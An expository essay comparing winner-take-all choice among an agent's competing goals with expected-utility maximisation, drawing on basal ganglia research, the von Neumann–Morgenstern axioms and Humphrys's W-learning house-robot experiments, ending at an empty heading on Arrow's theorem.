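# Winner-take-all choice among competing goals, compared with maximising expected utility

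## Several goals and one action at a time

A hungry, thirsty animal with a predator nearby can feed, drink or run. It has one mouth and one set of legs, so it can do only one of these at a time, and something has to determine which. Robotics researchers call this the action selection problem. Any agent, living or artificial, faces it when it has several goals and cannot act on all of them at once.

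One solution is winner-take-all choice, in which the most pressing need alone determines the action. If thirst is strongest, the animal drinks, and hunger and fear have no effect until one of them becomes stronger than thirst. Another solution is to score every available action on all the needs at once and take the action with the best overall score. The standard form of this method, which also allows for uncertainty about what an action will lead to, is maximising expected utility, the prevailing theory of rational choice. The two methods often lead to the same action, and an animal about to be eaten should run under either. They can lead to different actions in less urgent cases, where the choice also affects the second strongest need.

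### The winner-take-all rule

The fields that study this problem use different words for the same things, so two terms need defining. A *goal* is a part of an agent that ranks actions or outcomes by one concern, such as food or safety; many writers call it a "subagent". A *report* is the number a goal sends to a selector to indicate how strongly it favours its preferred action. A report may be just a firing rate or a variable in a program, so these terms don't imply little people inside the animal.

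The *winner-take-all rule* is to carry out the favourite action of the goal with the highest report and ignore the other goals. In symbols, if *a*ᵢ is goal *i*'s favourite action and *r*ᵢ is its report, the agent performs the *a*ᵢ with the largest *r*ᵢ.

Suppose an animal's hunger has a strength of 6, its thirst 5 and its fear 2 (the numbers are invented). The animal eats. If a rustle in the grass raises its fear to 9, it runs. If there is no rustle and a few minutes of eating lower its hunger to 4, it goes off to drink. The rule ignores how close the losing goals came to winning. While hunger was at 6, thirst would have had no influence on the choice whether it was at 5.9 or 0.1.

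Mysore and Kothari, in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, a review of how nervous systems choose, write the same operation as an equation. Each option has an input *x*ᵢ, and its output is *f*(*x*ᵢ) if *x*ᵢ is the largest of all the inputs, and 0 otherwise. A losing option therefore gets no share of the muscles, rather than a smaller one. The inputs must be comparable, so Mysore and Kothari give each option a quantity that permits "lawful comparisons along some common scale". The rule does not specify what that quantity should be. A goal's input might equal the value expected for that goal if the agent acts on it, or the loss expected for that goal if the agent acts on another one instead, and these can produce different behaviour.

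The rule's appeal is easiest to see in the animal. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) consider a creature with just these three behaviours. They say the salience, or urgency, of feeding depends on external conditions, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as energy reserves. Even a faint sign of danger should interrupt a meal, so the selector has to give some signals extra weight, some of it inherited and some learned. They also want a behaviour with a slight edge to win quickly and completely, without the losing behaviours distorting the animal's movement. Winner-take-all selection meets both requirements. An animal that tried to approach food and back away from a snake at the same time might fail to do either.

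Redgrave and colleagues also describe a drawback of letting one behaviour win quickly and completely. Eating reduces an animal's hunger until its thirst is stronger, a few sips reduce its thirst until its hunger is stronger again, and the animal keeps switching between the two. Switching between goals so often that none is served well is called *dithering*. The researchers' remedy is persistence, a temporary boost to whichever behaviour is already under way.

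### From ethology to the lamprey

The idea is older than its use in neuroscience. Prescott traces research on action selection back to ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and to McFarland's work from the 1970s onwards. Ethologists called it "behaviour switching" or "decision-making". Engineers met the same problem in practice when they began to build mobile robots out of many simple behaviours. Brooks's "subsumption architecture" arranges the behaviours in layers, and a higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one but not the reverse. This also gives one behaviour control over its rivals, but the designer fixes the ranking in advance, whereas under the winner-take-all rule the ranking changes with the reports. Redgrave and colleagues note that a fixed ranking becomes harder to work out as the number of behaviours grows.

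One proposal is that vertebrates have a dedicated selector, partly because it would need fewer connections. If each of *n* competing behaviours has to inhibit every other directly, they need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each only sends a signal to a central selector and gets one back, they need 2*n*. Ten behaviours would therefore need 20 connections instead of 90, and a hundred would need 200 instead of 9,900.

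The basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain, are the candidate for the selector. Their output neurons fire constantly, at around 60 spikes per second in primates, which inhibits the brain's movement centres. On the selection account, many brain regions send signals to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, and the region with the strongest signal is released from inhibition while the others remain inhibited. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney explain how a computational model from 2001 produces this result. The striatum sends each inhibitory signal to the output channel for one action, while a second structure, the subthalamic nucleus, sends excitation to all the channels. The winning action can proceed because its channel goes quiet, while the other channels become more active and block their actions.

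Stephan Guyenet explains this account in everyday language in his book *The Hungry Brain*, in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Guyenet On Motivation*. His example is the lamprey, a primitive parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain handle tracking prey, suctioning onto a rock and fleeing predators, and each submits a "bid" to the striatum, whose job is to "select the strongest bid". When a predator is nearby, the bid for fleeing is very strong and the bid for building a nest is weak.

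Alexander later changed his mind about the metaphor. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* he writes that "the brain isn't really an auction or an economy" and treats the bids as amounts of evidence about what would be best to do. This can change which action wins, because evidence from different sources can accumulate. Two moderate signals for one action could outweigh a single strong signal for another, which a strict winner-take-all rule among goals would not allow.

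### A model, and a disputed one

*Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection* (Coizet and Ambroggi, 2024) describes the view that the basal ganglia have some role in selection as widely accepted. The claim that the strongest bid wins is much more specific, and there is less evidence for it.

Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, present evidence that the basal ganglia have kept their basic layout for some 560 million years, from lampreys to primates. But they write that the mechanisms that give one behaviour priority over another "remain to be understood". Guyenet's passage presents as fact the step that these researchers left open. Mysore and Kothari are similarly cautious about nervous systems in general. They say that winner-take-all models fit many recordings, but that little is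 known about how real circuits carry out the operation.

Researchers also disagree about where selection happens. Redgrave and colleagues never claimed that the basal ganglia alone are responsible for it. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, describe a model by the neuroscientist Paul Cisek in which the cortex selects between possible reaching movements, while the basal ganglia and prefrontal cortex only bias the result. They also take seriously the possibility that there is no specialised selector, and that an animal changes from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable internal switch.

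A more direct challenge is the view that the basal ganglia mainly control how vigorously an animal moves. Dudman and Krakauer (2016) defend this view in *The basal ganglia*. Some of their better evidence comes from an experiment by Turner and Desmurget, in which monkeys reached for four targets, either in a learned sequence or in random order. When the experimenters inactivated one of the basal ganglia's output structures, the monkeys reached more slowly but still started their movements normally and chose the right ones. If every choice had to pass through that structure, inactivating it should have affected more than speed. The two views may not exclude each other. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019) propose in *The Urge to Decide and Act* that the basal ganglia supply an urgency signal that affects both the commitment to a choice and the vigour of the movement that follows.

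The newest evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple brake-release mechanism. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, recorded from an output structure of the basal ganglia in mice that were reaching for water. If the structure acted as a brake, its activity should fall during a reach, but it rose. Silencing the structure suppressed reaching instead of releasing it, and a pause of 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a reach in progress. The experiment is weaker evidence about winner-take-all choice itself, because the mice did not have to choose between competing goals.

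Humphries and Gurney concede that the 2001 model "was flawed at the outset" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It seems right to judge the lamprey example that way too. An engineer could build a winner-take-all agent on purpose, and the merits of the design would not depend on what fish do. Even if lampreys do choose this way, that would not show that they choose well.

### Expected utility

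The rival design gives each outcome a single score using a *utility function*, *u*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so the animal's food, water and safety all go into one number. The simplest way to calculate an outcome's score is to add up its values for the separate goals, with fixed weights.

An action seldom guarantees one outcome. If action *A* leads to outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its *expected utility* is the average utility, weighted by probability:

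EU(*A*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an agent choosing between £100 for certain and a lottery ticket that pays £1,000 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The ticket's expected utility is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent takes the £100. The agent prefers this even though the ticket pays £200 on average, because it values £1,000 only four times as much as £100.

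The best-known case for choosing this way starts from conditions on preferences and derives the formula from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in 1944. Their agent has preferences between *lotteries*, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each (a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1). In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, the conditions are these four:

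- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a swim or a walk, it may want either or not mind which, but it cannot simply lack a view.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk prefers tea to milk.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. To use the sums that Airiau and Grandi, in *Uncertainty & Decision*, chose for their illustration, there is some chance of €10 million, with nothing otherwise, that the agent would rate as equal to a certain €9 million.
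- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

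The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything or has utilities inside it. Philosophers disagree about whether utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient way to describe a pattern of preference. A goal's report, by contrast, is a signal that has effects inside the agent. An agent made of competing goals, with no utility function, might still meet all four conditions, and its choices would then be indistinguishable from those of an expected-utility maximiser. Whether a winner-take-all agent meets them depends on the choices its reports produce.

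Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires all the conditions. Many deny that it requires completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, because an agent may have no opinion about some comparisons. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without violating the other conditions.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known counterexample to independence. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and somebody draws one. In the first choice, option A pays £1,000 on green or blue, option B pays £1,200 on green only, and both pay nothing on red. Many people take B. In the second choice, the payoffs on green and blue are the same as before, but both options now pay £1,000 on red. This makes A a certain £1,000, and many of the same people switch to it. Only the payoff on red has changed, and it is the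 same for both options, so independence implies that the change shouldn't affect the choice. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices, yet it hardly seems irrational to prefer a sure thing.

### Cycles, pumps and dominated choices

Breaking one of the four conditions is not necessarily a mistake. A critic has to show what the agent loses by breaking it, and three terms recur in these arguments.

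A *preference cycle* is a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, which violates transitivity. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. In the textbook's example, an agent with this cycle starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again and is three pence poorer. An agent that foresaw the whole series might not accept every trade.

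An option is *dominated* if an available alternative is better for at least one of the agent's goals and worse for none. An agent can choose a dominated option without trading with anyone. For example, suppose two bushes offer equally good berries at equal risk, but only one is beside a stream. For a thirsty animal with no other concerns, going to the other bush is dominated.

Because of that difference, the case against winner-take-all choice involves two separate questions. The first is whether somebody who understands how such an agent chooses could exploit it with a series of offers that it accepts one by one and that leave it worse off. The second, which would remain even if no such person existed, is whether an animal that goes to one place for food and then another for water ends the day with less food, less water or more danger than it could have had while pursuing the same goals.

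## What each goal reports

The winner-take-all rule doesn't specify what the goals should report. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, worked out several answers in the mid-1990s and tested some of them on a simulated robot. *W-learning* (1995) introduced his main idea, that a goal should report what it stands to lose. He compared this with other methods in a 1996 conference paper, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, and in a much longer doctoral thesis with the same title and year.

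### Where the numbers come from

Each of Humphrys's goals is a separate learner that uses *Q-learning*, a method of learning from rewards that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. At each time step the learner observes the state of the world, *x*. After an action *a*, it receives a reward *r* and observes the new state, *y*. For each state and action, it stores an *action value*, or Q-value, written *Q*(*x*, *a*). This is its estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards.

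Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *n* steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. Humphrys used 0.6, so a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it arrives now, 0.6 if it arrives one step from now and 0.36 if it arrives two steps from now.

After each step the learner adjusts one stored value:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*y*, *b*)]

The part in square brackets is the latest estimate of the action's value, which is the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the new state. The learning rate α determines how far the stored value moves towards that estimate. If α takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the stored value is the average of all the estimates so far. In Watkins's example, an animal finds a waterhole. The last step before the water gains a high value first, and the steps leading up to it gain value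 on later visits.

A robot with several goals has several of these learners in one body, each with its own rewards. A dirt-collecting goal might receive 1 when the robot picks up dirt and 0 otherwise, while a firefighting goal receives 1 when the robot puts out a fire. Each goal's favourite action is the one with the highest action value for that goal. A lone learner needs these values only to rank its actions, but Humphrys proposed using their sizes to decide between goals. He called the goals "agents" and their reports "W-values", and named his methods after these terms.

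### The level and the loss

The simplest report is the action value itself. If *a*ᵢ is goal *i*'s favourite action, its *level report* is

*W*ᵢ(*x*) = *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ)

Humphrys called this method "W=Q". When the same set of actions is available to every goal, it amounts to taking the action with the single highest value under any goal. It needs no learning beyond what has already been done for each goal.

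A level report doesn't reflect how much depends on the choice. In one of Humphrys's illustrations, a goal values its four possible actions at between 2.49 and 2.52. Its level report is 2.52, which could easily be the highest of all the goals' reports, even though the goal would lose at most 0.03 if another goal won.

Adding a constant to a goal's rewards exposes the same weakness. Suppose one goal receives 0.4 for success and 0 otherwise, and another receives 1.5 for the same success and 1.1 otherwise. They rank actions identically, because the second goal receives an extra 1.1 at each step whatever the robot does. With γ at 0.6, this bonus adds 1.1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.75 to all its action values, so its level report is higher than the first goal's in every state, although it has no more at stake.

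A *loss report* avoids this by subtracting. If goal *k*'s favourite action is the one the robot will otherwise take, goal *i* reports

*W*ᵢ(*x*) = *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − *Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ₖ)

The bonus appears in both terms and cancels out. A goal's loss report is low when all the actions serve the goal about equally well, or when they differ greatly but the winning action happens to serve it well.

Humphrys considered an intermediate measure, the difference in value between a goal's best and worst actions. This also removes the bonus, but it is a poor guide to what the goal would lose. The other goals choose actions for their own purposes, and these will often be better for the losing goal than its worst action. Calculating the loss requires information about what the other goals would do.

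His example with two goals and two actions shows how the reports can disagree. The last two columns follow from the action values.

| | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Level report | Loss report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Goal 1 favours action 1 and goal 2 favours action 2. With level reports, goal 1 wins by 1.1 to 0.9 and the robot takes action 1, so goal 1 gets 1.1 and goal 2 gets nothing. With loss reports, goal 2 wins by 0.9 to 0.1 and the robot takes action 2, so goal 2 gets 0.9 and goal 1 still gets 1. Students of animal behaviour call it opportunism when an animal makes a small detour like this from one pursuit to pick up something useful for another.

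Making goal 2 stronger would fix the level reports in this state, but not in every state. Multiplying goal 2's values by 1.3, for instance, would raise its report to 1.17 and let it win. Humphrys showed the problem by adding a second state with the positions reversed, where goal 2 values the actions at 1.1 and 1, and goal 1 values them at 0 and 0.9. Goal 2 should give way there, but the same multiplier raises its report to 1.43 and widens its lead. For level reports to select action 2 in both states, the multiplier would have to be above 1.22 for the first and below 0.82 for the second, so no single multiplier works. Loss reports select action 2 in both states without any adjustment.

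Neither action in the table is dominated, since each is better for one of the goals. Humphrys prefers action 2 because he assumes that overall success is roughly a combination of what the goals receive. He therefore judges two ways of running a winner-take-all contest by a standard close to the adding rule, under which action 2 scores 1.9 and action 1 scores 1.1.

### Learning the loss from experience

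A goal can calculate its loss directly only if it has a value for the winning action, and it may not have one. For example, two goals might control different sets of movements, so that one has never learned anything about the other's actions. In *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, an online version of the relevant thesis chapter, Humphrys adds that the winner may respond to things the losing goal can't sense, and so seem erratic.

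His solution, *W-learning*, is for each losing goal to observe what happens to it and keep a running average. When goal *k* wins in state *x*, every other goal *i* updates its report:

*W*ᵢ(*x*) ← (1 − α) *W*ᵢ(*x*) + α [*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*ᵢ) − (*r*ᵢ + γ max *Q*ᵢ(*y*, *b*))]

The first term in the square brackets is the expected value to goal *i* of its best action. The part in round brackets is goal *i*'s reward for the step that goal *k* chose instead, plus the discounted value of goal *i*'s best action in the new state. The difference is goal *i*'s loss on that occasion.

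Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal's best action is worth 1 to it, but another goal wins. The winner's action gives the losing goal no reward and leads to a state where its best action is worth 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, that is worth 0.48 now, so the goal has lost 0.52. The next time the robot is in the same state, the winner's action again gives no reward but leads to a state where the losing goal's best action is worth 1, so the loss is 0.4. The goal's report for the original state is now the average of the two losses, 0.46.

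The winning goal does not update its report. A goal that wins should, on average, receive what it predicted, so its measured loss would be zero. If it kept updating, its report would fall towards zero while the losing goals' reports settled at their own losses, which are generally positive. One of the losing goals would then overtake it, the new winner's report would start to fall, and the lead would keep changing forever. Humphrys also rejected the opposite approach, in which losing goals keep adding their losses to their reports, because the reports would then grow without limit.

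Freezing the winner's report lets the contest settle. A challenger can take the lead only by exceeding the frozen number, so each new leader has a higher report than the last. The process must stop because there are finitely many goals, and so finitely many expected losses. Humphrys sketched a proof for worlds with finitely many states, provided that the expected losses are all different. Each state ends up with its own winner, and different goals can win in different states.

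Because the leading goal's report is frozen, nothing will correct it if it was too high when the goal took the lead. Humphrys therefore started all reports at zero or below. A goal could still take the lead permanently after a single, unusually large loss, so he also chose winners partly at random at first, favouring high reports, and gradually reduced the randomness. This allows each goal's loss to be measured several times before a lasting winner emerges.

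Reports can also be negative, which means that a goal does better when it loses. This happened in an earlier, simpler simulation of an ant-like creature that carried food to a nest while avoiding predators. The food-seeking goal received a reward for picking up food, but the creature could carry only one piece at a time and had to visit the nest before the goal could earn another reward. The nest-seeking goal could sense where the nest was, but the food-seeking goal couldn't. While the creature was carrying food, the food-seeking goal's reports were all negative, between −0.098 and −0.008, and the nest-seeking goal usually took over. The creature gathered food efficiently although no part of it had a plan for doing so.

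### Negotiating the loss

If all the goals choose from the same actions, each already has a value for whatever its rivals favour. The losses need no averaging, and the robot can settle the contest afresh at every step. Humphrys called this method *Negotiated W-learning*, although it involves no learning apart from the original Q-learning. It works as follows:

1. Pick a goal at random as the leader and set its report to 0.
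2. For every other goal, calculate how much it would lose if the robot took the leader's favourite action.
3. If the largest of these losses is higher than the leader's report, the goal with that loss becomes the leader, the loss becomes its report, and the process returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise, take the leader's favourite action.

In the two-action example, suppose goal 1 leads first, with a report of 0. Goal 2 would lose 0.9, so it takes the lead. Goal 1 would now lose only 0.1, so goal 2 keeps the lead and the robot takes action 2. If goal 2 leads first, also with a report of 0, goal 1 takes the lead with a loss of 0.1, then goal 2 takes it back with a loss of 0.9, and the robot again takes action 2.

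With more goals, the robot can take different actions in exactly the same state, depending on which goal is randomly chosen to lead first. In one of Humphrys's examples with three goals, goal 1 would lose 3 from goal 2's preferred action, goal 2 would lose 9 from goal 3's, and there are no other losses. If goal 2 leads first, goal 1 takes over with a report of 3 and wins, because its action causes the others no loss. If goal 3 leads first, goal 2 takes over with a report of 9 and wins, because goal 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it.

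With *n* goals, the process takes at most *n* + 1 rounds, which is nine for the eight goals in Humphrys's main experiment. Over nearly 40,000 steps, it took two rounds 68% of the time and three rounds 30% of the time, and it never took more than five.

The negotiation stops when no other goal would lose more from the leader's action than the leader stood to lose when it took over, but a different action might still make the largest loss smaller. Humphrys described a method that examines every available action, finds the largest loss each would cause to any goal, and takes the action whose largest loss is smallest. This method isn't winner-take-all, because it can select a *compromise action*, one that is no goal's first choice. He expected it to perform better than negotiation but did not test it.

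### The house robot

Humphrys tested his methods in a simulated house, a grid of squares with walls, entrances and a power plug. People constantly cross from one entrance to another, leaving dirt. Fires start at random and spread. The robot has to collect dirt, return to the plug to recharge and empty its bag, put out fires by moving onto them, keep strangers in view and stay out of the family's way. It must get close to a person to tell whether they are family or a stranger. It can sense the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it has no memory. At each step it can move in one of eight directions or stay still.

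An outside score measured how well the robot did. It gained 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 for getting in the way of a family member, 0.1 for each step on which there was a stranger it couldn't see, 0.1 for each step on which a fire was burning, and a further 0.5 if the fire was large.

Three of the methods served as comparisons for the reports. In the first, a single Q-learner tried to learn directly from the outside score which action to take. The second was a program Humphrys wrote by hand that dealt with fire, people, a full bag and dirt, in strict order of priority. The third used a design by Long-Ji Lin, in which five goals each suggest an action and a central switch learns from the outside score which goal to follow in each state.

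The report methods had no such switch, and Humphrys used eight goals for them, including three new ones: heading for open space, following walls and identifying people. He tried two forms of W-learning. In the first, each goal learned its losses using only the few things it could sense. The smoke-seeking goal, for instance, gave the same report for smoke in a given direction whether or not there was also dirt around that another goal would pursue. In the second, a neural network gave each goal a report that could depend on everything the robot sensed.

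These are the best scores he found:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded priority list | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each goal using its own senses | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, using everything the robot senses | 14.871 |
| Level reports | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The single Q-learner scored low mostly because the problem was hard to learn, so its score is weak evidence against maximising one overall total. The robot could be in about 1.2 million states, with nine possible actions in each. That gives 10.8 million action values, far too many to learn one by one, so the learner had to generalise from limited experience using neural networks. Humphrys accepted that nothing could beat the single learner if it had unlimited time, separate storage for every value and a world that met the method's assumptions.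 The eight goals needed only 1,440 action values between them, because each dealt with a small part of what the robot sensed.

The priority list's poor result is more informative. Humphrys wrote several such programs and reported the best, which still scored less than half as much as negotiation. A fixed order of importance doesn't let the robot pick up nearby dirt on its way to something more important.

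The comparison between level and loss reports is less clear than the two-action example suggests. Negotiation, which uses exact losses, beat level reports by almost three points, but both forms of W-learning did worse than level reports. Humphrys gave two reasons. The first is that the house seldom produces situations like the example. The goals mostly involve moving in some direction, and if switching from one direction to another makes little difference to goal 1, the two directions are probably similar. The switch then makes little difference to goal 2 either, so its value of 0 for action 1 becomes something like 0.8, and little is lost if the wrong goal wins.

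The other reason is that the learned losses were inaccurate. When goals used only their own senses, their estimates averaged over situations in which rival goals favoured quite different actions. Humphrys trained the neural-network version by letting goals win at random, so each report reflected the average loss over all possible winners rather than the loss caused by the goal that would actually win. The success of negotiation fits this explanation, since it uses the same kind of report without these errors. Even so, the paper concludes that the choice between level and loss reports is "perhaps still an open question".

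Humphrys described his comparison as "far from the last word" and wanted to repeat it in a world where opportunism mattered more. That caution seems right, because the results come from a single simulated world. Each figure is also the best score that a search found, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary across repeated searches.

W-learning produced some of the intended division of labour. In the best solution of the first form, the goal of identifying people had a fairly large reward but a negative report in seven of the eight directions in which an unidentified person might appear, because the stranger-watching goal already made the robot approach these people to see who they were. The plug-seeking goal had almost no influence, because the goal of heading for open space took the robot past the plug often enough.

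### How the goals got their strengths

In Humphrys's design, a goal's strength depends on the size of its rewards. Doubling all of a goal's rewards doubles its action values. Its highest-valued action stays the same, but its level reports double, and so does its loss from any given rival action. Humphrys left the reports unscaled because he wanted some goals to be stronger than others. Whether numbers from different goals can share a common scale is a separate problem.

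He set the house robot's reward sizes with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It started with random sets of eight reward sizes and tested each set by running the robot and recording its outside score. It then combined and altered the more successful sets to produce new ones, for about 30 generations. He ran a separate search for each type of report.

Reward sizes can have a large effect on which goal wins. In the ant simulation, Humphrys compared a creature good at gathering food with one good at avoiding predators. The reward for shaking off a predator was 0.17 in the first and 1.23 in the second, while the rewards of the other two goals were nearly the same in both. The predator-avoiding goal won in 16% of states in the first creature and 49% in the second.

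The house-robot experiment shows that a winner-take-all robot can earn a high total if its goals are tuned to earn it. The goals had no access to the outside score while they competed, but the search had already used it to set their strengths. One overall measure of success had in effect decided how much each goal should count, as the weights do in a utility function. The experiment doesn't show how well the robot would do if its goals' strengths were set some other way.

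The strengths that worked best also depended on the type of report. Firefighting had the largest reward of the eight goals under level reports, at 1.00, but the fifth largest under negotiation, at 0.34. Identifying people was third under level reports and first under negotiation. These numbers are settings that happened to work with a particular way of choosing between the goals, so they don't measure how important each task is.

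The tuning also makes it harder to compare the report methods with the learned switch. The switch had five goals instead of eight, all with rewards of 1. The size of the rewards couldn't affect its choices, because each goal sent it only a top-ranked action. The switch had to learn from the outside score which goal to follow in each of a vast number of states, while the search for the report methods had to find only eight numbers.

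### From single-minded to dithering

Humphrys described the most obvious alternative to the winner-take-all rule but didn't test it in the experiment. This adding rule, which he called "Maximize Collective Happiness", sums every goal's value for each action and takes the action with the highest total. He pointed out that it is a natural choice if the outside score is roughly the sum of the goals' own rewards. He also described a version that minimises the goals' total loss. When the goals share the same actions, this version always picks the same action as the adding rule, because an action's total loss is a fixed amount minus its total value.

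Humphrys arranged the methods on a scale of single-mindedness. Level reports are at one end, which he labelled a "fanatical one-track mind", because the winning goal ignores all the others. Methods based on the largest individual loss, such as W-learning and negotiation, are in the middle, which he labelled "opportunism". One goal usually has control, but another can take over if it would otherwise lose a lot. Methods that add across goals are at the far end, which he labelled "dithering", because he expected them to keep most goals moderately satisfied but finish nothing.

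Humphrys based this ordering on argument and examples, not on measurements of the robot's behaviour. His main example against adding has seven goals and two actions. Goal 1 values action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 0, while the other six each value action 1 at 3 and action 2 at 5. The totals are 28 for action 1 and 30 for action 2, so the adding rule takes action 2. If each goal instead reports what it would lose by not getting its preferred action, goal 1 wins easily, because it would lose 10 and each of the others would lose only 2. Humphrys argued that such a large gap means goal 1 may never get another chance, and that sacrificing that goal could reduce the total in the long run.

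The argument is weaker than it looks, because an action value already includes future rewards. Goal 1's value of 0 for action 2 accounts for the opportunities it would lose later, although with γ at 0.6, rewards more than a few steps away count for very little. If the adding rule fails here, the heavy discounting may be the cause more than the adding.

Humphrys also gave an example that favours adding up the goals' values. Each of four goals values its own favourite action at 1, and goals 1 and 2 value goal 4's favourite at 0.99. All other values are 0. Goal 4's action has a total value of 2.98, while each of the others has a total of 1. But if negotiation starts with goal 4 in the lead, goal 3 takes over because it would otherwise lose 1. The other three goals then each lose 1, which is not enough to displace goal 3. The robot has spared one goal a loss by imposing the same loss on three.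 Humphrys thought such cases would be rare, since different goals will usually have a lot at stake in different states.

The thesis also describes a problem with both the reports and the adding rule. Each action value is calculated as if its goal will choose every later action, but another goal may win the next step. A goal can therefore win a step because of a reward it never gets to collect. Humphrys thought this problem would often solve itself under W-learning, because a goal's loss report rises as its reward gets closer, so a goal that has begun to make progress tends to keep winning.

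Under the adding rule, an action's total is a sum of predictions that can't all come true, because each depends on a different goal being in control from then on. Humphrys concluded that to maximise its goals' combined reward over time, an agent should add their rewards, not their action values, and learn from the sum as a single Q-learner.

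## Comparing strengths across goals

Comparing the strengths of two goals assumes that they are measured in the same units. Suppose an animal's hunger and thirst each have a strength between 0.2 and 1, depending on how long it has gone without food or water. Multiplying all of hunger's values by ten doesn't change how hunger ranks the available actions, so an animal with only that goal would make the same choices as before. But hunger's values now run from 2 to 10, which is always higher than thirst's, so hunger wins every contest and the animal never drinks.

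The hunger goal's preferences don't determine which set of utility numbers is right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the scale of every utility function open, so it gives no way to convert units of hunger's utility into units of thirst's.

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example in which a mismatch is fatal. A rabbit can go left, to safety, or right, towards food with a wolf in the way. For the food goal, left is worth 0.62 and right 0.8, while for the wolf-avoiding goal, left is worth 0.95 and right −0.4. These values include a correction to one arithmetic error in the original. Simpkins used the example to argue against the adding rule, but the same numbers can be used in a winner-take-all contest, with either level or loss reports.

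| Rule | Original values | Food values multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Level reports | food 0.8, wolf 0.95: go left | food 8, wolf 0.95: go right |
| Loss reports | food 0.18, wolf 1.35: go left | food 1.8, wolf 1.35: go right |
| Adding rule | left 1.57, right 0.4: go left | left 7.15, right 7.6: go right |

The multiplication makes the rabbit go to the wolf under all three rules. The adding rule needs a common scale as much as the winner-take-all rule does, so this objection favours neither design. It counts a little more against level reports, because a constant bonus can inflate them, so they need a common zero point as well as a common unit.

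Rescaling each goal's values to run from 0 to 1 gives them a common range, but it also makes the worst outcome for every goal equally bad, so that missing a meal counts for as much as meeting the wolf. Choosing the goal with the largest standard deviation across its action values doesn't help either, because multiplying a goal's values by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten. Simpkins describes this method and points out that it still requires comparable rewards.

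Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, argues that one agent can have goals with no common measure, such as income and love, so there may not always be a right unit for comparing them. The usual reply is that the agent chooses between them, and its choices reveal the rate at which it trades one for the other. Edmonds considers this circular unless the rate inferred from one choice also predicts others. His example is a chess player who judges positions by the number of pieces, the control of central squares and the time left on the clock. The trade-off between these can change with the position and the opponent, which suggests to him that the trade-off results from the decision rather than causing it. This is a problem for anyone trying to discover an existing agent's scale. An engineer designing an agent can choose a scale, but the choice needs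 a justification from outside the goals.

### Arrow's theorem inside an agent

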